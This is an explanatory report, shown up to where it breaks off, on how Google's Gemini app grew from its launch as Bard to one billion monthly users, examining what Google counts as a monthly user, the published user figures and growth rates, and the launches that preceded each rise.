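# How Google's Gemini app grew to one billion monthly users

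## From Bard to the Gemini app

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant for the general public. People can type, speak, or upload a picture or file, and it replies in text, speech or images. It runs on phones and computers, and as a website. Google launched it in March 2023 under the name Bard and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. By August 2026 it had more than one billion monthly users, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

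An assistant of this kind uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Google's post opening access to Bard, compared such a model to a prediction engine. Given a prompt, the model selects one likely word at a time until the reply is complete. It does not always select the most likely word, because that would make its answers dull. The procedure does not itself check whether the reply is true.

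### Why Google released a chatbot

OpenAI, an AI company then far smaller than Google, released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Management feared that people would ask a chatbot their questions instead of using Google Search.

When ChatGPT came out, Google had the technology for a general chatbot but had not released one. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network ChatGPT runs on. In 2021 it had unveiled a conversational model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), and in May 2022 it had announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let members of the public try a version of LaMDA.

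Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, attributes this to quality. At a conference in 2025, he said of Google's chatbot, "It still had a lot of issues at that time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). In an April 2026 podcast interview, summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land, he added that the internal version he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google perhaps held itself to a higher standard than others did.

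Grant and Metz also mentioned the risk to Google's reputation, but they added a commercial reason. Digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told them that Google had "a business model issue".

Neither man was a neutral witness, since Pichai was explaining an embarrassing delay years afterwards and Awadallah ran a startup that was building similar technology. Later events give Pichai some support. Albergotti (2025) recalls in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* that critics attacked Bard at its launch for "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), and that Google's image generator later embarrassed the company by putting women and people of colour into pictures of Vikings and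 Nazis. But concerns about quality cannot fully explain the delay, because the chatbot that Google released in March 2023 ran on a small version of the same LaMDA and still made plain mistakes. Google seems to have lowered its standard for release at least as much as it improved the model. Pichai came close to saying so in remarks quoted by NDTV, where he recalled knowing that "the window had shifted" when ChatGPT appeared.

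### The launch of Bard

In December 2022, Google gave Sissie Hsiao, who had run its voice assistant since 2021, a hundred days to build a chatbot, according to 9to5Google (2025). Grant and Metz reported that Google was meanwhile reassigning staff from research, Trust and Safety, and elsewhere to work on new AI products.

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that it would go first to "trusted testers" and to the public some weeks later. It would use a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people. Bard opened on 21 March 2023, between 80 and 110 days after Hsiao received the assignment in December, so she roughly met her hundred-day target.

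Google launched Bard cautiously, opening it only to people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who had to sign up. It called Bard an "early experiment" and capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. In the launch post, Hsiao and Collins acknowledged that Bard had given the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant when someone asked for easy indoor plants.

Google presented Bard as separate from its main business, calling it "a complementary experience to Google Search". A "Google it" button under Bard's replies suggested search queries and opened Search in a new tab. Pichai's February announcement had also treated Bard and Search separately, introducing Bard as its own service and, under another heading, promising AI features inside Search. Google has developed Bard and those features side by side ever since, so people can now ask a Google AI questions in several places without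 using the chatbot.

Bard spread quickly to other countries. On 10 May 2023 Google dropped the waiting list, opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories, and added Japanese and Korean to English (Hsiao, 2023, *What's ahead for Bard*). By then Google had also replaced LaMDA with a more capable model, PaLM 2. The European Union had to wait until 13 July, when Google opened Bard across Europe and in Brazil and made it available in over 40 languages (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023, *Bard's latest update*). The Star's *Google launches ChatGPT rival Bard in EU, Brazil* (2023) linked the European delay to the bloc's plans to regulate AI. Krawczyk and Subramanya wrote only that Google had consulted policymakers and privacy regulators about the expansion.

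By February 2024, less than eleven months after the launch, the website was available in more than 230 countries and territories. Google had few places left to open it, so new countries can explain little of the later growth. The phone apps may explain more, since they arrived afterwards and in stages.

### The new name and the phone apps

Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023 and renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini on 8 February 2024. In *Bard becomes Gemini*, Hsiao (2024) explained that Bard had always been meant to give people direct access to Google's AI models, and that Gemini was now the most capable family of them. She also introduced a paid tier that day, Gemini Advanced, which gave subscribers Google's largest model at the time for $19.99 a month. She mentioned that the AI features in Gmail and Docs, then called Duet AI, would be renamed Gemini too. Much of the later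 confusion about what "Gemini" means began with that post.

The larger change for users was on the phone. Owners of Android phones, which run Google's operating system, could get Gemini by downloading a new app or by opting in through Google Assistant, the older voice assistant that Gemini has since been replacing. They could then open Gemini the way they normally opened Google Assistant, by saying "Hey Google" or, on some phones, by pressing the power button or swiping from a corner of the screen. Gemini opened on top of whatever was on the screen, so a person could ask about an article while reading it. It also took over many of the old assistant's voice functions, such as setting timers and making calls. The rollout began in the United States in English, and Google promised to add more places, along with Japanese and Korean, from the following week.

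iPhone owners got no separate app at first. Google put a switch inside the Google app, the one that people mainly use for searching, and tapping it opened a chat with Gemini. The dedicated iPhone app came nine months later, on 14 November 2024, when Marquardt (2024), in *The Gemini app is now available on iPhone*, announced it for App Stores around the world. It brought Gemini Live, a mode for spoken conversation in which the user can interrupt or change the subject, to the iPhone.

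For about three months, iPhone users could reach Gemini through either the Google app or the new Gemini app. On 18 February 2025, Google emailed them that Gemini was leaving the Google app and asked them to download the new one, according to Android Central's *Gemini is no longer available in the Google app for iOS* (2025). People who had used Gemini in the Google app now had to install a second app or use a browser.

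From 27 November 2024, Google also let people use the mobile app with accounts from Google Workspace, its package of Gmail, Docs and other office software for organisations (Google, 2024). Google's help index for the app now has instructions for Mac and Windows versions, and for using Gemini on a smartwatch or through headphones.

### A change of leadership

Hsiao led the product for its first two years. On 2 April 2025, Google told staff that she was stepping down immediately and that Josh Woodward would replace her, which a company spokesperson confirmed, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down* (2025). Woodward kept his job running Google Labs, which builds experimental products. He had overseen the launch of NotebookLM, a popular tool that can turn a user's documents into something like a podcast.

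Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI lab DeepMind, wrote to staff that the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". Albergotti, who broke the story, took it as a sign that competition between AI companies was shifting from models to the products built around them. He noted that Google had released arguably the best model in the world the week before, but OpenAI had drawn more attention with an image generator.

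Some of the groundwork for what followed predates Woodward. Google had moved the app's team into DeepMind by October 2024 to get new models into the app faster, and the separate iPhone app also dates from Hsiao's time. Hassabis, who had announced Woodward's appointment, stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026, six days before Google announced the billion users, and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Google's *Featured authors* page still lists Woodward as vice president for Google Labs, the Gemini app and AI Studio.

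### One name, several products

Google now uses the name Gemini for so many products that one person can use half a dozen of them in a day and open the Gemini app only once. One example is Dana, a hypothetical accountant in Chicago who has an iPhone and whose employer pays for Google's office software.

Google offers AI-written answers in Search as well as in the Gemini app. AI Overviews, launched in May 2024, are short answers that appear above the links. AI Mode, which began as an experiment in March 2025, is a conversational form of Search that lets users ask follow-up questions. According to Google's help page, it splits a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and combines the findings. A Gemini model writes the answers, and the exchange looks much like a chat in the Gemini app, but the user is still in Search. AI Mode and the Gemini app are especially easy to confuse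 on the iPhone. In 2024 the Google app had a switch that led to Gemini, and today a button on the app's home screen leads to AI Mode.

At work she has Gmail draft a reply to a client. The draft comes from Gemini in Workspace, formerly Duet AI, but the product she is using is Gmail. Later that morning she runs an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, which a colleague has set up to match invoices with payments. The agent runs in Gemini Enterprise, the workplace product that Pichai (2025) introduced in *Gemini Enterprise* on 9 October 2025. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, offers the product as an app for employees and a platform where developers build and manage agents.

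On the train home, Dana opens the Gemini app and asks it to plan a weekend in Milwaukee. This is the first time all day that she has used the product whose growth this report describes. She would still be using the Gemini app if she had signed in with her work account or asked it to draft an email, even though the draft would end up in Gmail.

In the evening she trades messages with My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Pichai (2024) named Snapchat's owner among the customers for Google's Gemini models, so a Gemini model may help generate the replies, even though Google does not own Snapchat. The Gemini models are the underlying technology, which Google builds into its own products and also sells to others.

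It is unclear whether Google counts people who use Gemini in the Chrome browser, Google Messages or cars as Gemini app users. Its help index lists these under "other Google products", separately from the phone app and the website, but the company may not count users the same way.

User numbers for "Gemini" differ enormously depending on whether the name means the app or the models that Google also uses in other products. In October 2024 Pichai told investors that all seven of Google's products with more than two billion monthly users were using Gemini models, and that AI Overviews would now reach more than a billion people a month. Neither figure measures use of the Gemini app, which reached a billion monthly users almost two years later.

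Most figures for the app itself are counts of monthly or daily active users. *Monthly active users* are the users a company counts as having used a product at least once in a month. *Daily active users* are those it counts as having used the product on a given day. If Dana opens the Gemini app on that one train ride and not again that month, she adds one to the monthly figure, the same as a colleague who talks to it every morning. But she is included in the daily figure on only one day, while the colleague is included every day.

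## What Google counts as a monthly user

Google has not published its rule for counting a monthly user of the Gemini app. When the app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) noted that Google had not explained how it defines the term. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (2026) found that neither Google's post nor a thread on X by Josh Woodward, who runs the app, explained how Google had measured its figures, over what period, or what qualifies as a monthly user. Google does not appear to have explained this since. The remaining evidence is indirect, and the best is a privacy page where Google lists what belongs to the app.

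### People, users and active users

Google has described the Gemini app's one billion users in several ways. Pichai wrote on X that "1B+ people are now using" the app every month, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reports Gemini App Is Its Fastest Product to 1 Billion Users*. Google's post that day used "people" in its headline and "monthly users" in its text. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, found two more versions in Alphabet's October results. The earnings release referred to "one billion users" without giving a time period, and the presentation referred to "1B+" monthly active users.

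Google gave its figures for the end of 2025 and for July 2026 as monthly active users, but Search Engine Journal noticed that the word "active" was missing in August. A company could drop the word to loosen its count, because "active" usually implies that the user did something. The word was back in the October presentation, which still showed more than a billion, so the August wording was probably just less careful. The app may instead have reached a billion on a stricter count between August and October.

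"Monthly" is also ambiguous. It could mean a calendar month or a rolling period, such as the latest 30 days, which gives a new total each day. A Google spokesperson said in August that the app had passed a billion the week before, according to tbreak's *ChatGPT and Gemini both cross 1 billion users*. That suggests a rolling count, although Google might have finished adding up July's users that week.

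### A person, an account or a device

A company that runs an online service can count accounts and devices directly, but not people, and the three totals can differ a good deal.

Suppose that in one month Dana, the accountant, uses the Gemini app with her personal account on her iPhone and home Mac, and with her work account on her office laptop. A couple both ask Gemini questions on a shared television that has one Google account on it. A student uses the Gemini website on a phone and a library computer without ever signing in.

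| | People | Accounts | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The couple | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The student | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 6 |

A count of accounts or devices can overstate the number of people if some have more than one, or understate it if some share them. Even a small error can matter near a round number. If Google counts accounts and the average user has 1.1, a billion accounts belong to about 909 million people.

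Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers show what Google could count. Google keeps some data, including how often a person uses Gemini, until that person deletes their Google Account, so it could easily count accounts. It also collects device identifiers, so it could count devices. When someone uses Gemini without signing in, Google processes data such as the IP address and browser type but does not connect that data to an account. A count of accounts would therefore leave out people who aren't signed in, and Google would have to count browsers or devices to include them.

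To count people rather than accounts, Google would have to work out that Dana's two accounts belong to the same woman. It has not said whether it tries to do this. Perhaps the most likely method is to count accounts, with some allowance for signed-out visitors, but no public statement confirms this.

### Which uses of Gemini belong to the app

Journalists have been unsure what the count covers since the early figures came out. In April 2025, Schoon wrote in *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing* that it was not clear whether the figures from the US hearing included Gemini in Gmail and the Workspace apps. Six months later, Li (2025) wrote in *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* that the latest figure "should just be" for the standalone app on Android, iOS and the web.

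In *How Google Got Its Groove Back and Edged Ahead of OpenAI*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) also asked whether using Gemini through Docs or Gmail made someone a "Gemini user". After a reader pointed out that Alphabet's results had given the number for "the Gemini App", Willison presumed that the number covered the Android and iPhone apps plus direct visits to the Gemini website.

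Some coverage in August 2026 was more definite. According to Ars Technica's *Gemini becomes Google's fastest-growing product ever as it hits 1B users* (2026), the billion are people who open the app or website at least once in the month to enter a prompt or use Gemini Live. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* also limited the count to the app and the website, "and nothing else". Neither passage gives a source at Google for the rule, though it may well be right.

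The news agency AFP seemed to describe a broader count in a story that New Vision published as *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* (2026). AFP reported that Google based the milestone on how many people use the app "across its ecosystem". That could mean the app on every kind of device, or Gemini in everything Google makes.

The older figures rule out the second reading. In October 2024, Pichai told investors that AI Overviews would reach more than a billion people a month. The figure for Gemini that month was 90 million, as Schoon reported from the court hearing. If Google had been counting everyone who encountered a Gemini model in Search, the figure would have been at least ten times as high.

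Google also reports its other AI products separately. AI Mode has passed a billion monthly users, according to The Next Web. In his published remarks from Google's *Q4 earnings call* in February 2026, Pichai gave the app's monthly active users and the paid seats sold for Gemini Enterprise on separate lines. This is weaker evidence, because the same person could be counted in both figures.

The privacy page is the closest thing to an official definition of what the app includes. Google lists the services it calls "Gemini Apps" there, and adds that it sometimes calls them the "Gemini app", the name it uses when reporting user numbers. The list includes the website and browser sidebars, the iPhone and Mac apps, and Gemini on Android phones and paired devices. It also includes Gemini in the Chrome browser, in Google Messages in some places, on Google TV, on Android XR headsets, and in cars.

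Google introduces this list with the words "include only", and Gmail, Docs and AI Mode are not on it. This supports the view that the user count excludes Workspace, but the list also includes far more than the app and website that Ars Technica described. Google wrote the list to show which services its privacy terms cover, so it may include different services when it counts users.

The list also shows why "the standalone app" is hard to define on Android. The Google app hosts Gemini on Android phones even if the owner has downloaded the Gemini app, and many people never go through the Gemini app. In late 2025, about twice as many Android users in the United States reached Gemini through the operating system as through the standalone app, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower in BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's user growth has slowed*.

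Leaving the website aside, counting only people who used the standalone app would miss roughly half to two thirds of Gemini's American Android users. For every 100 people who used the app, about 200 used Gemini through the operating system. If all 100 were also among the 200, there were 200 users altogether, and the count would miss half of them. If the two groups did not overlap, there were 300, and it would miss two thirds.

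What Google counts may also have changed over time. Li's list of platforms in October 2025 did not include a Mac app, but Google's August 2026 post included Mac users in its data about the app. Each new platform can add users to the total even if Google's definition stays the same. Google has not said whether it has kept the same definition since its first figures.

### Four hard cases

Someone who says "Hey Google, set a timer for ten minutes" to an Android phone, without tapping the Gemini icon, probably counts as a monthly user if Gemini has replaced Google Assistant on that phone, because Google's privacy list explicitly includes Gemini as the phone's default assistant. Google's August post also mentioned "voice only" users among the 63% who talk to Gemini, so users evidently do not have to type. But those voice-only users might all be talking inside the app, and it is debatable whether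 speaking to a phone counts as opening an app under Ars Technica's rule.

People can activate Gemini by accident, for example by pressing the phone's power button or making a noise that resembles "Hey Google". Under Google's privacy notice, if Gemini responds, Google treats what it picked up "like a normal activation", but the notice covers data handling, not how Google counts users. Ars Technica's rule would exclude someone whose Gemini panel opens and closes without a prompt. If the phone overhears a conversation and Gemini answers, Google might count the phone's owner as a user, but nobody outside Google can tell. Accidental activations add to the monthly total only when the person does not use Gemini on purpose that month, so they matter less than their frequency might suggest.

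It is also unclear whether Google counts someone who opens Gemini inside Chrome. Google's privacy list includes Gemini in Chrome, but the list was not written as a rule for counting users, and the rule reported in Ars Technica and The Next Web appears to exclude it. The answer affects the total only for people who use Gemini in Chrome and nowhere else that counts.

Google may well count Dana twice, once for each account, but this case has the least evidence. The privacy page notes only that different data terms may apply to work accounts. Pichai's word "people" suggests that Google counts her once, but it is weak evidence because Google uses "people" and "users" interchangeably for the same billion.

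### How the figure gets misreported

Because the term is vague, the number is easy to mistake for a different measure. In October 2025 the payments trade site PYMNTS ran the headline *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*, though the article correctly gave the figure as monthly active users, the term in the remarks that Google (2025) published. The two measures differ because a person can download an app and never open it, or use Gemini on the website or through an Android phone's assistant without downloading anything.

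The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the number of people "regularly using" Gemini had more than doubled in a year to 900 million. If one use a month is enough to be counted, that figure doesn't show regular use. The newspaper also put the number on a par with OpenAI's count of active ChatGPT users, but OpenAI usually reports weekly users, which The Next Web put at 900 million in February. A person who uses a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts.

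The Next Web warned its readers about that difference, but it made two other slips. It described a billion monthly users as roughly one in eight people alive, which is true only if every user is a different person. It also wrote that about 63% of users talk to Gemini "rather than type", but Google had said only that 63% talk to it. Only some of that group are "voice only" users, and the rest presumably type as well.

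## The published user figures, from 90 million to one billion

Ten figures for the Gemini app's monthly users have come out since the spring of 2025, all from Google. Two appeared on a slide in a court case. Google announced the other eight at its yearly I/O developer conference, with its quarterly results, or in its August 2026 post about reaching one billion monthly users.

| Date | Monthly users | Occasion | Google's qualifier |
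|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | Slide in the US search antitrust case | None reported |
| March 2025 | 350 million | The same slide | None reported |
| 20 May 2025 | 400 million | I/O conference | "over" |
| 23 July 2025 | 450 million | Second-quarter results | "more than" |
| 29 October 2025 | 650 million | Third-quarter results | "over" |
| 4 February 2026 | 750 million | Fourth-quarter results | "over" |
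| 19 May 2026 | 900 million | I/O conference | "surpassed" |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | Second-quarter results | None |
| 11 August 2026 | 1 billion | Post on Google's blog | "officially surpassed" |
| 28 October 2026 | 1 billion | Third-quarter results | "has reached" in the release, "1B+" in the presentation |

The dates for the slide's figures are the months those figures describe. The other dates are announcement days, because Google has not said which days or weeks each count covers. Google appears to have published no newer figures as of early December 2026.

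Google usually gives its user figures as minimums. At I/O in 2025, Google (2025) put the app at "over 400 million monthly active users", and that July Google reported "more than 450 million". Pichai (2025) used "over" for the 650 million in October, as did Google for the 750 million in February. In July 2026, however, Pichai (2026) gave the figure in *Q2 2026 earnings call* as 950 million, without "over" or "more than", and the graphic beside his remarks also showed "950M". SiliconANGLE later reported the number as "above 950 million", which may well be true, but Pichai did not say "above".

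### The court slide and the years before it

The two oldest figures became public in April 2025. According to Schoon, Google showed the slide as the US Justice Department was arguing that the company should not be allowed to extend its dominance in search into AI. The technology news site The Information first reported the slide.

A company in that position benefits from looking small. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* advised caution for this reason.

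The March figure can be partly checked against Google's next announcement. On 20 May, Google told developers, whom it wanted to impress, that the app had "over 400 million" users. If the true number in March had been far above 400 million, the app would have had to lose users that spring, or Google would have had to use a broader count in court than on stage. Both seem unlikely, so the March figure is probably about right for whatever Google was counting. The October 2024 figure of 90 million has no similar check. If it was too low, growth over the following winter was slower than it appears.

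Google does not appear to have published a user count for Bard, or for Gemini in the months after the name change. In January 2025, the Wall Street Journal wrote that it was unclear how many people used the chatbot, according to a summary by the financial site TipRanks.

Bard had no public users before it opened in March 2023, and the app had 90 million about 19 months later, so the slide implies a rough average gain of just under 5 million users a month. Over the next five months, the app gained about 52 million a month. The average for the early period doesn't show how growth varied within it. Bard may have grown quickly in 2023, as Google opened it in more countries, and then stalled, or it may have stayed small until the phone apps spread.

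### The goal of 500 million

Google's leaders set a target for Gemini before any user figures were public. At a strategy meeting in December 2024, Pichai told staff that "the stakes are high", and the aim was for Gemini to become the 16th Google product with 500 million monthly users, Android Authority reported, crediting CNBC. Pichai also conceded that Google had "some work to do in 2025 to close the gap" (9to5Google, 2024).

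The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Pichai wanted the chatbot to have 500 million users by the end of 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Wants 500 Million Gemini AI Users by Year’s End* also relayed their account. The evidence for the goal is second-hand, but the two accounts agree on the number.

The goal must have looked bold to outsiders. The Journal noted that Gemini was the 54th most downloaded free iPhone app that Wednesday, while ChatGPT was fourth. Gemini had 90 million users in October 2024, so meeting the goal meant growing more than fivefold in a little over 14 months, or by about 28 million users a month.

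Pichai probably knew that his target of 500 million users was less ambitious than it looked. If the app grew steadily between the two dates on the court slide, by either the same number or the same percentage each month, it already had 200 to 250 million users by mid-January, so he was asking for that number to roughly double again in a year. The app passed 500 million between the July and October announcements of 2025, at least two months early.

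### No figure in April 2026

In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) gave no monthly user figure for the Gemini app, leaving a gap in Alphabet's published figures. He told investors that Google's consumer AI subscriptions had had their strongest quarter ever, mainly because of the app. He also reported a 40% rise in paid monthly active users of Gemini Enterprise, the separate workplace product.

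Pichai's April remarks gave no user count for the Gemini app, AI Mode or AI Overviews. Google seems to have been saving the figures for I/O, which was only weeks away, rather than hiding disappointing ones. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) put the Gemini app above 900 million users, AI Mode above one billion and AI Overviews above 2.5 billion.

The app gained about 150 million users between February and May. Because of the omission, nobody outside Google can tell how many of them arrived before the end of March.

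### The announcement of a billion users

Pichai announced on X on 11 August 2026 that Gemini had reached one billion monthly users, and called it Google's "fastest growing product ever". Google published a short blog post, and Woodward wrote about what the company had learned "from the first billion, and what's coming next" (Li, 2026, *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next*). Gemini was the 14th Google product to reach a billion users, joining Search, Gmail, YouTube and others. Pichai had counted 13 such products at I/O in May.

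Most of Google's post was about how people use the app. Besides the 63% who talk to Gemini, Google reported that one in five Gemini Live interactions involve a live camera feed or shared screen, and that 38% of school requests include an attachment. By then, Gemini on Android could use more than 40 other apps to carry out tasks such as booking a ride. Li added that new study features and support for over 60 regional dialects were coming.

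Some of these statistics are hard to interpret because Google left out the comparison. Busy parents are "43% more likely to use voice for everyday tasks", but Google did not say who they were compared with. "Power users" of the Mac app prompt about twice as often as "other surfaces". That could mean that the Mac app encourages heavy use, or just that the figure covers people who already use Gemini heavily.

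The two totals in the post are more informative:

- **Images.** Gemini was generating more than 150 million a day. That comes to about 4.5 billion in a 30-day month, or four to five for each monthly user. Many users presumably make none, so others must make a good many.
- **Apple devices.** The app had more than 100 million active users on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Li worked this out as over a tenth of the total, which holds if Google counted them over a month. The post did not give a period.

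Google did not say how many users pay. SiliconANGLE pointed this out and noted that Google had not published subscriber counts for its paid AI tiers, which it listed at $7.99 to $100 a month. In April, Pichai reported 350 million paid subscriptions, but that total covered the whole company, with YouTube and the storage plan Google One as the main contributors.

Alphabet repeated the one billion figure in its results on 28 October, but Rijo observed that its documents gave no figures for daily use, paying AI subscribers or revenue from the app. Alphabet's revenue and earnings fell short of forecasts, and its shares dropped more than 10% in after-hours trading that evening, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

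### How fast the app grew

The gaps between the announcements vary from under three weeks to more than three months, so the raw gains are not comparable. The table below converts them to monthly averages, which assume that every figure is exact and that the two court figures date from the middle of their months. The last column shows the constant monthly growth rate that would have produced the same rise.

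| Interval | Gain | Average gain per month | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 260 million | 52 million | 31% |
| March to May 2025 | 50 million | 23 million | 6% |
| May to July 2025 | 50 million | 24 million | 6% |
| July to October 2025 | 200 million | 62 million | 12% |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 100 million | 31 million | 5% |
| February to May 2026 | 150 million | 44 million | 5% |
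| May to July 2026 | 50 million | 24 million | 3% |

Between I/O and the July results, the app gained 50 million users in 2025 and another 50 million in 2026. Both intervals lasted 64 days, so the app added users at the same rate in both years. But its percentage growth fell by more than half, from 12.5% to 5.6%, because it started from 900 million users in 2026, compared with 400 million in 2025.

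The absolute numbers describe this app's growth better than the percentages do, though both are correct. A straight line from 350 million users in March 2025 to 950 million in July 2026 rises by 37 million a month and stays within about 60 million of every published figure. A curve between the same two points that grows about 6% a month is nearly 100 million too low in October 2025. The app's growth has therefore been closer to adding a similar number of users each month than to speeding up as the number of users rose. The percentages have fallen largely because similar monthly gains are a smaller share of a larger base.

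The app gained about 500 million users in the year to May 2026 and about the same number in the year to July. In the year to October it gained about 350 million, or 54%, by Rijo's calculation. The smaller gain is not clear evidence of a sharp slowdown, because the year to October excludes the exceptional gain of 200 million from July to October 2025, and "1B+" is only a minimum for the new total.

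Rounding matters even more over short intervals. Every figure Google announced before the billion is a multiple of 50 million. If Google rounds down to the nearest such multiple, "over 650 million" could mean anything up to 700 million, and each gain in the table could be off by almost 50 million in either direction.

The rise from July to October 2025 holds up under this test. The true gain would be between 150 and 250 million, or 47 to 78 million a month, and even the bottom of that range is about equal to the highest possible rate for the interval before or after. The apparent pick-up in early 2026 is much less certain. Average growth could have been as high as 47 million a month before February and as low as 29 million afterwards, in which case growth slowed, although the table shows it speeding up.

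SiliconANGLE dated Pichai's 900 million figure to June, but he gave it on 19 May. Dating it a month later would nearly double the apparent growth rate up to the July results.

### The last 50 million

The table leaves out the 20 days between 22 July, when Google reported 950 million users, and 11 August, when it reported more than a billion. Taken literally, these figures imply growth of 76 million users a month, three times the pace of the preceding two months and faster than in any period in the table.

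The published figures don't establish that growth accelerated, because steady growth could have produced them too. Suppose the app gained a steady 24 million users a month all summer, rising from 935 million in May to 985 million on 22 July and 1.001 billion on 11 August. Google could truthfully have announced in May that the app had "surpassed 900 million" and rounded the July figure down to 950 million.

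The two counts may also cover different periods. Pichai gave the 950 million figure while presenting results for April to June. If it described the end of June, the app had about six weeks to gain the next 50 million instead of 20 days, which lowers the pace to roughly 36 million a month. The figure was given without "over", which might suggest it was not rounded down, but this explanation works either way.

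The October figure of "1B+" is weak evidence against a surge. If the app had been gaining 76 million users a month, it would have had nearly 1.2 billion by 28 October, and Google could have given investors a higher figure. At 24 million a month, it would have had about 1.06 billion, which Google would naturally report as "1B+". However, Google may have stopped announcing every additional 50 million users after passing one billion.

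## The launches before each jump

Every rise in the Gemini app's user numbers followed a launch, because Google updates the app so often. Google's *Release Notes* list changes on about 50 dates between November 2024 and July 2026, or roughly one every two weeks. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a launch brought in users. The number of people who could use the new feature also matters, as does whether growth then sped up. Google appears to have said how many new users it gained for only one launch, the image editor Nano Banana.

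### Before May 2025

The app grew fastest in percentage terms between October 2024 and March 2025, from 90 million monthly users to 350 million. No single launch stands out as the cause, and Google did not publicly attribute the rise to anything.

Several releases that winter were open to all users. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model in the app on 11 December and made 2.0 Flash the app's main model on 30 January. It opened document uploads to all users on 20 February. On 13 March it let free users try Deep Research, which gathers material from many websites and writes a report, and Gems, versions of Gemini that a user sets up for a particular task. The March features came too late to explain much of the rise.

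Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Albergotti considered arguably the best model in the world, came later still. Subscribers got it on 25 March. Free users got it on 29 March, so they had it for only the last three days of the month.

The separate iPhone app, released on 14 November 2024, fits the dates better, but it probably brought in too few people to explain the jump. In August 2026, Google said the app had a little over 100 million active users on iOS. Even if it already had 100 million in March 2025, all of them new to Gemini, that would leave 160 million of the winter's 260 million new users unexplained. Unless iPhone use was much higher then than in August 2026, most of the growth came from Android phones or the website.

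Growth slowed just as Gemini 2.5 Pro became free. The app gained about 23 million users a month between March and the I/O conference in May, less than half the winter average of 52 million. Rounding may exaggerate the slowdown, but there is no sign that a leading model quickly brought a surge of new users.

Google also added an image editor to the app in late April, four months before Nano Banana, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini Gets a Major Image Editing Upgrade, and It’s Bananas*. The April editor already let people change a photo by describing the change in words. It produced no comparable craze, so Nano Banana's success must have depended on more than that ability.

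### Veo 3 in the summer of 2025

Google launched Veo 3, which makes eight-second videos with sound, on 20 May 2025. It announced the 400 million figure the same day, so Veo 3 can only have affected later counts. At first, only subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a new plan sold in the United States, could use Veo 3 in the app.

By 23 July, people had made more than 70 million videos with Veo 3, which Pichai called "a viral hit" in remarks Google published that day. The total averages about 1.1 million videos a day and includes those made in Flow, Google's separate filmmaking tool. There were presumably far fewer users than videos, since a subscriber can make many.

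The app gained about 24 million users a month that summer, almost exactly as many as in spring, so there was no jump to attribute to Veo 3. Veo 3 could still have attracted people who saw its clips online and opened the app out of curiosity.

Shortly before the July results, Google also added a feature that turns photos into videos, but it had little time to affect the figure of 450 million. Google was also adding the feature to Google Photos, where using it would not make someone a user of the Gemini app. Veo 3 stayed popular, and Pichai reported over 230 million videos made with it by the end of October.

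### How Nano Banana spread

Google added the image editor Nano Banana, technically named Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to the app on 26 August 2025, about a month into the period when the app gained 200 million users. Users upload a photo and describe the change they want, without selecting areas or adjusting settings as they would in ordinary photo software.

A user can upload a picture of an empty room and ask for green walls, then a bookshelf, then a sofa. Gemini is meant to leave the rest of the picture unchanged with each edit. The user can also combine photos, for example to appear with their dog on a basketball court.

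The main improvement was that people still looked like themselves after an edit. Sharon and Brichtova (2025) explained in *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* that a portrait that is "close but not quite the same" feels wrong to people who know the person. Their team had focused on keeping a person or pet recognisable from one picture to the next. This made the editor much better for pictures that people wanted to show their friends.

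The model had a following before Google announced it. In early August, Google entered it under a codename on LMArena, a website where people compare outputs from two unidentified models and vote for the better one. Product manager Naina Raisinghani had made up the codename "Nano Banana" from two of her nicknames at 2:30 in the morning (Marini, 2026, *How Nano Banana got its name*). Users liked the model's edits, found the name funny and spent weeks guessing who had made it.

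In the best-known trend after the launch, people turned selfies into realistic toy figurines of themselves. Woodward traced the trend to an influencer in Thailand and said it then spread to Vietnam and Indonesia, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*. In India, people made portraits of themselves in sarees and in the style of old films. Anyone who saw these pictures could copy the idea with their own photo, which is harder to do with a useful text answer.

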